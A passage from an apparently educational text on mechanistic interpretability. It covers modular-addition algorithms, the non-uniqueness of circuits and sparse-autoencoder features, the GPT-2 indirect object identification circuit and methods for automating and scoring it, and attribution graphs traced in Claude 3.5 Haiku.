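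The second test measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b, as it should in the Pizza but not in the Clock. The researchers divided the spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit. They got 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Cutting the embeddings down to a single circle reduced the constant-attention network's accuracy to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

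When the researchers varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks in these experiments had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future work.

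### Are these really two algorithms?

Two later papers dispute the distinction. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, such as 7 and 15 in the earlier example, and several frequencies together leave only one. The researchers compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and at this level of description, how a network combines two points on a circle is an implementation detail.

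Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared, and examined the values entering the MLP neurons. If attention had done the Clock's multiplication, these values would form a circle, with one point for each sum. In networks with ordinary attention, they mostly formed a filled disc, as the Pizza requires. The values also formed a disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

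This is good evidence that most of the computation happens in the MLP, even with ordinary attention. But the two kinds of network are not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found that neither always distinguishes the two, but the difference in gradient symmetry was large (0.78 on a measure of the distance between distributions, compared with 0.21 for the distance test). They suggest that attention does a little multiplying, which affects a few neurons. On this evidence, a typical network with ordinary attention mostly uses the Pizza algorithm, with some use of the Clock.

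The original network may have been further from the Pizza than that. In an ideal Pizza, the extra factor means that cos w(a + b) alone can explain at most 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variance. Nanda and colleagues found that it explained at least 93 per cent in all ten directions. Their network used a different modulus and was trained on a much smaller share of the data, so the later results don't settle how it worked.

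Theorists have also asked why each of these neurons specialises in one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequency to the neuron's random starting weights. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron doesn't always learn a single frequency, so analysts should check for specialisation instead of assuming it.

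In a large language model, a circle may not indicate modular arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, Meta's language model, computes sums over weekdays and months with ordinary base-10 addition, even though language models represent these concepts as circles, which seem well suited to a Clock or a Pizza.

### Several explanations of the same network

The Clock and the Pizza came from separately trained networks. Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR that a single network can also have several explanations that pass the same tests. None of the networks in their larger set of experiments had only one circuit interpretation. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

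Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers used an automated method to delete the connections that mattered least to the output, and ran it separately on groups of common and rare tokens. The 75 resulting circuits differed in a way that suggested separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in six small transformers that used two rules. The scores also depended heavily on the evaluation method, a problem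 that recurs with GPT-2.

Feature dictionaries vary too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2. Moving some entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed some information. But larger dictionaries don't simply get closer to a list of basic features, because the penalty on using many entries favours one entry for "blue square" over separate entries for "blue" and "square". When the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, an entry for Albert Einstein split into entries for science, famous people and German, among others. This second SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, so its list wasn't definitive either. The researchers recommend choosing a dictionary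 size to suit the task.

Even dictionaries of the same size differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and found that dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared just 30 per cent of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 smaller dictionaries trained on GPT-2, where on average a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the others. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. They were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, so an analyst looking for a rare trigger can't assume that a second dictionary would contain the same entry for it.

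Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on the analyst's goal. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations, provided each works for that purpose. Two circuits that differ in a few redundant connections may predict the same behaviour. But the Clock and the Pizza predict different behaviour for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so it is worth finding out which one a network uses.

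### Stopping at one end

To learn which variables the network uses, an analyst working from the inputs has to continue past the embeddings to the layers that combine the variables. The embeddings show only which variables are available. Nanda and colleagues found a sixth frequency that the rest of the network barely used, and Zhong and colleagues found extra circles that contributed little to the answers.

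An analysis that stops at the output has different gaps. Both algorithms give the right answers, and both produce logits with waves in a + b − c. Zhong and colleagues could tell from the size of the correct logit that the constant-attention network wasn't a Clock, but only because they had worked out what a Clock should produce and checked it against every input pair. The logits alone don't show whether attention or the MLP does the multiplication. The evidence for that came from the values entering the MLP, which an analyst could reach by working from either the input or the output.

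An analyst who can't investigate further should at least list the algorithms that fit the evidence and look for inputs on which they would perform differently. For circular embeddings, those inputs are pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. A Clock should handle these pairs as well as any others, but in the Pizza network they were the first to fail when all but one of its circles were removed.

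## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: tracing back from the output

Unlike a network trained only to add, a language model has so many behaviours that analysts usually pick one to explain and ignore the rest. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a small piece of English grammar back through GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their analysis became the standard example of output-first tracing. Researchers have since used it to test many methods for automating such work, and some of those tests have exposed weaknesses in the original analysis.

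### The task and the quantity traced

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they measured the difference between the two names' logits:

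logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u_Mary − u_John) · x

Here x is the final vector in the residual stream after a rescaling step, and each u is the row of the output matrix for that name. Since x is a sum of the outputs of all the components, each head adds separately to the difference. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them.

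The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, so it often gave substantial probability to other words. As in the earlier example of Paris and Rome, comparing two names can't show what makes the model predict a name at all.

### Path patching

A head in layer 7 might write to the output directly, or it might affect the output only by changing what a head in layer 9 does. Ordinary activation patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head.

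1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its activation from the corrupted run and holding every other head at its original activation. Recompute the MLPs, and record the value that the receiver would now have.
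3. Run the original sentence once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any route that passes through them. If the logit difference falls sharply, the direct path from sender to receiver carries information that the model uses to produce the answer. The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

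### From the answer back to the repeated name

The researchers began with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Only a few heads near the top had a large effect. Three of them, which the researchers called name movers, raised the logit difference and attended mostly to Mary, with an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these three heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights and converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

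A name mover would also copy "John" if it attended to it, so something must direct its attention to "Mary". A head's query helps determine which words it attends to, so the researchers next used path patching to find heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When they patched the paths from all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject.

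These heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed the other way. A simple sum predicted the resulting logit difference fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

The position signal p is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. The name signal t takes the same values, or 0 when the name is unrelated. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the researchers measured −3.16, so the model favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary. Position matters more than the name itself. The heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and an analyst who expected them to copy names could easily have missed this.

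The next step back traced the S-inhibition heads' values to heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, here "went". The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which record at each position the token just before it. The full circuit has 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

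| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the attended name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the attended name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
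| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |

The evidence is weaker towards the bottom of the table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran out of time to check how the duplicate-token and induction heads work. Their explanation also omits the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer had little effect on performance, but the model could not do the task when they removed all of them.

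### How well the circuit scored

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated everything outside it except the MLPs. They replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences containing three different names, calculated separately for each template. These averages preserve information about the sentence's grammar but not about the repeated name. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved both, because every such sentence repeats a name, and the ablated heads could still have supplied that information.

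Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full model M. The circuit's logit difference fell short of the model's by 0.46, so it achieved 87 per cent of the original 3.56. But a model may have two mechanisms that do the same job, and finding one of them would be enough for a perfect score. The researchers therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and compares what is left:

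incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model produced only small differences in F between the two, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A search for the worst sets then found a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something that the model can use. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

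Minimality requires each head to affect the logit difference, at least after some other heads are removed. Every head met this criterion, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, though the search for the worst sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits. An analyst who measured only faithfulness would have chosen the smaller circuit and missed the backup heads.

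### Self-repair and heads that lower the right answer

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated the three name movers to check that there were no others. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to copy Mary and one of the negative heads had begun to increase the logit difference. This self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret.

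Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and, when an analyst ablates it, later heads add 1.7 more than before. The analyst measures a drop of only 0.3. Path patching to the output avoids this underestimate because it holds the later heads fixed, which is why it identified the name movers even though ablating them had little effect. But it does not detect heads that are idle until other heads fail, so Wang and colleagues had to ablate the name movers and repeat the trace to find them.

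"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, but the paper does not test this. The eight backup heads were chosen with an arbitrary threshold and don't all behave alike. Four resemble name movers even before the ablation, while others copy both names or favour John.

The two negative heads attend to "Mary" as name movers do, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a form of hedging that limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. A complete account of why the model predicts "Mary" must include these heads, but a search for components that support the answer will miss them.

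### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver and interpreted each group of heads by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which every component has a connection, or edge, to each later component that reads its output. Starting at the output, it tries removing each edge into the current component by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted input. It removes the edge for good if

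D(without the edge) − D(before) < τ

D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the reduced model's output probabilities are from the full model's. The analyst chooses the threshold τ. The algorithm then moves back one component at a time until it reaches the input.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. ACDC also recovered much of the IOI circuit, but it missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference as its measure. These heads lower the score of the right answer, so removing them improves the logit difference, and ACDC discards them. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

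Conmy and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the measure and the corrupted inputs. In one case, the order in which ACDC tried the edges also made a difference. They also doubt that the manual IOI circuit is a reliable standard for judging the methods, since it contains 1,041 edges and people who report such circuits often admit that they don't fully understand them. They also ran the methods on networks with reset weights. Two rival methods still had some success, which suggests that they are more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

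ACDC is slow because it has to test every edge separately. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a

The bracketed term is the change a patch would make to an activation a, and ∂M/∂a is the gradient of the output measure M. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied this method to edges and found that it recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC, on average across their tasks.

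Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps responding at the same rate throughout the patch, which is often false for attention. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two names, and Mary's score is 5 higher than John's. The softmax gives Mary 99.3 per cent of the weight. A patch that makes John's score 5 higher than Mary's cuts Mary's share to 0.7 per cent, a fall of 98.7 percentage points. But at the starting point the weight hardly responds to small changes in the scores, so attribution patching predicts a fall of less than 7 points.

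A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as a way to make the resulting circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for changes in the gradient. Neither method makes the effects of separate edges independent. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of intervening on one path can depend on another path into the same component. Its method trains a network on known circuits to predict new ones, and in preliminary tests it was competitive with methods that start from scratch each time.

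These methods produce a list of heads or edges, but explaining what each one does is still largely manual, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* notes. IOI has also become a poor test of whether AI agents can take over that step, because the answer is widely available online. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 response that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists particular head numbers, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

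### How the ablation method changes the score

The circuit's score of 87 per cent depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the method. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from individual corrupted sentences rather than averages. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence also lowered the scores. Across these variations, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100 per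 cent, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the ratio, which gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Taking the ratio for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. On the real data, the second procedure also gave much higher scores.

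The circuit's scores varied widely between sentences. It scored consistently higher when John's name came first in the opening clause than when Mary's did. Under some settings the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences. One response is to look for a separate circuit for each sentence, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does.

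Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation method, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Position is the same in the original and corrupted inputs, so patching that edge changes nothing, which implies that it isn't part of the circuit. But setting the edge to zero destroys the position information and breaks the program, so the edge is part of the circuit under zeroing. Conmy and colleagues had searched this network by patching but scored the results against the edges that matter under zeroing. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for searching and scoring, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

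In IOI, the effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zeroing the output can remove whatever leads the model to predict a name, while patching in the output from a sentence with three other names leaves that in place. The choice of corrupted inputs therefore partly determines which behavior the circuit explains, and a description of the circuit is incomplete without them.

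### Patching a direction inside a layer

An attention head or MLP layer can carry many signals at once, so analysts also look for the direction that carries a particular one. They can do this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden values:

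h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The network's output equals its input, which reaches the output only through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose an analyst runs the network on 1 and patches from a run on 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum of h₁ and h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the analyst had patched h₃. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

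Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 by searching for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. A successful patch should lower the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP raised it by 8 per cent. Patching along one direction found by DAS lowered it by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, where the signal should be according to the circuit, lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, and by 127.5 per cent after a similar removal.

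Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components in GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

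The reply also argues that the test for an illusion would reject h₃ itself in the small network. Removing the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output reduces the patched result from 5 to 1.8. But the remaining direction is shorter than length one, and the usual formula for patching along a direction requires length one. Rescaling the direction brings the result back to 5, so this example doesn't undermine the test.

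The two groups agree more than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they too found that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the name, while patching along a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70 per cent of cases. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most in layer 8, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but patching along a direction confined to those two heads changed the answer less than 20 per cent of the time, so the signal seems to be spread across more heads than their circuit includes. A successful patch along a direction trained with DAS is a reason to investigate the surrounding circuit, but not yet evidence that the model uses that direction.

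### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers who choose their own ablations, tasks and measures can't easily compare results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed all three. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a test called ARC. The models range from GPT-2 small to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For a circuit C in a network N, faithfulness is

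f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of size, the benchmark measures f for circuits containing between 0.1 per cent of the network and all of it. It then reports the area under the resulting curve, called the performance ratio, and the area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance.

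The performance ratio and the distance measure different things. On IOI in GPT-2, the best performance ratio in a later competition was 2.43. A ratio above 1 means the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did. A method can achieve this by leaving out components such as the negative heads. An analyst who wants to know what the model does should look for a distance near zero.

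*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on the competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives circuit-model distances (lower is better) for some of these methods and for existing ones.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
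| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Competition entry with stable-sign edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not reported |

The last entry discards edges whose estimated effect is positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. It has one of the best scores on IOI but does badly with Llama on multiple-choice questions. Integrated gradients, which should improve on the simple estimate, does worse than it on both question-answering tasks with Llama. Progress on IOI is therefore an unreliable guide to progress on other tasks, and distances on IOI are already near zero, so there is little room for improvement. The gap between the two versions of attribution patching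 also fits what Miller and colleagues found, since the benchmark evaluates every circuit with corrupted inputs, which gives an advantage to methods that also use corrupted inputs to find circuits.

A distance near zero doesn't mean a method has found the right edges. The benchmark includes one model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, so its designers can check how well each method ranks true edges above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.73 with corrupted inputs and 0.78 with average values, although the version with average values did much worse on GPT-2. Integrated gradients on activations scored 0.81. These scores come from a different model, but they suggest that methods can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly while making many mistakes about the mechanism.

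The benchmark also tested ways of finding a variable inside a layer. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS, which trains on labelled examples, did best, and that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. The researchers had specified the variables in advance, so this result doesn't show whether SAE features are useful for tracing, as in the later attribution graphs of larger models.

### From one behaviour to others

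Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where GPT-2 would fail. If the model finds the correct answer, Mary, by ruling out the repeated name, John, then repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, and GPT-2 assigned John a higher probability than Mary 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

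The prediction is evidence for the circuit, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without it. The same experiment shows a limit of their three-step rule, which discards both names here and leaves no answer. The model still gave Mary the higher probability in about 77 per cent of these sentences. The S-inhibition heads now attended to Mary's second mention too, a pattern that never occurs in the original templates. The circuit therefore explains a behaviour on 15 kinds of sentence, but does not fully explain what the model does on slightly different ones.

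Parts of the circuit also appear in other behaviours. The induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads show the expected attention patterns on random token sequences, and Conmy and colleagues note that researchers found negative components in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. But the same kind of head can play different roles in different circuits. Induction heads usually raise the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, whereas in IOI the S-inhibition heads use their output to identify the position to avoid. An analyst who recognises a head in a new circuit can form a hypothesis about its role but still needs to test it.

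It is also uncertain whether these findings transfer to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that write directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

A model's mistakes on the original task are even harder to explain. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines IOI on 60,000 prompts, and the model gets 640 of them wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9 per cent of the prompts but explain none of its errors.

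## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing back through learned features

Wang and colleagues described GPT-2's circuit as a set of attention heads, but a head or an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing an output back through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

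### Building the dictionary first

An SAE is not ideal for tracing because it re-expresses the activations at one point in the network and leaves the computation between points unchanged. If a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, the effect still passes through neurons that respond to many things. A transcoder instead learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

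Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

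Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, dᵢ is everything that feature i writes, joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants. The two terms do the same jobs as in an SAE, but tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average token activates about 235. It predicts the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. When the researchers replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50 per cent of prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest predictions. They estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take one high-end AI chip about 3,800 hours.

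Building a dictionary of features before choosing an output to explain resembles the Circuits team's cataloguing of InceptionV1. But training fits the features of all layers together, and researchers explain later features in terms of earlier ones only when they trace backward from an output. The method therefore combines output-first tracing with the cataloguing that makes input-first building demanding. Lindsey and colleagues call the method "bottom-up", meaning that it makes few assumptions about what mechanisms the model contains.

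### Tracing one token back to the prompt

The replacement model picks the right token only half the time, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected version then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

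With attention frozen, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

The vector d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from s to t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before that of t. All the attributions into t add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25, and an error term adds 0.5. The total is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and "Dallas" accounts for two thirds of it.

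These attributions are exact for the corrected version because its attention cannot change, whereas attribution patching gives estimates. But because the attention is fixed, the attributions don't explain why the model attended where it did.

The trace starts at the logit of a chosen output token, moves back to the features that feed it, and continues until it reaches the prompt's tokens or an error term. The result is an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers take the size of each attribution, ignoring its sign, and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. They put these numbers in a matrix A and sum the influence along paths of every length:

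B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. Hundreds can remain, so they manually group features that play the same role on the prompt.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues multiply the activations of a group of features in the original model by a negative number and measure the effect on later groups and on the output. They label and group the features before seeing the results. The procedure holds activations at the chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

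### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

The attribution graph shows two routes to the answer. Features for "Dallas", with some help from "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" activate another group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups raise the logit for "Austin", partly through features that promote that word. The labels are approximate. One "Texas" feature is about the state's law and government, and one "say Austin" feature is active on text about landmarks in central Texas.

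When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features stopped activating and the say-a-capital group barely changed. The most likely answers became Albany and Sacramento, each with a probability of about a third. Suppressing the say-a-capital group led to answers that were not capitals.

In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability. Using "Georgia" features gave "Atlanta" at 78 per cent. The same swap worked for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire (whose capital was Constantinople), but the researchers had to activate those features four times as strongly.

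These swaps are good evidence for the two steps, because memorising a sentence about Dallas would not explain the answer "Sacramento". The experiments at the higher strength are weaker evidence of how Claude normally works. The graph also contains a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so Claude seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude is trained to predict the next token, so it might write a line of verse without regard to rhyme and look for a rhyming word only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected this when they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

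Tracing back from "rabbit" showed that an important part of the circuit was active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. These later promoted "rabbit" as the final word.

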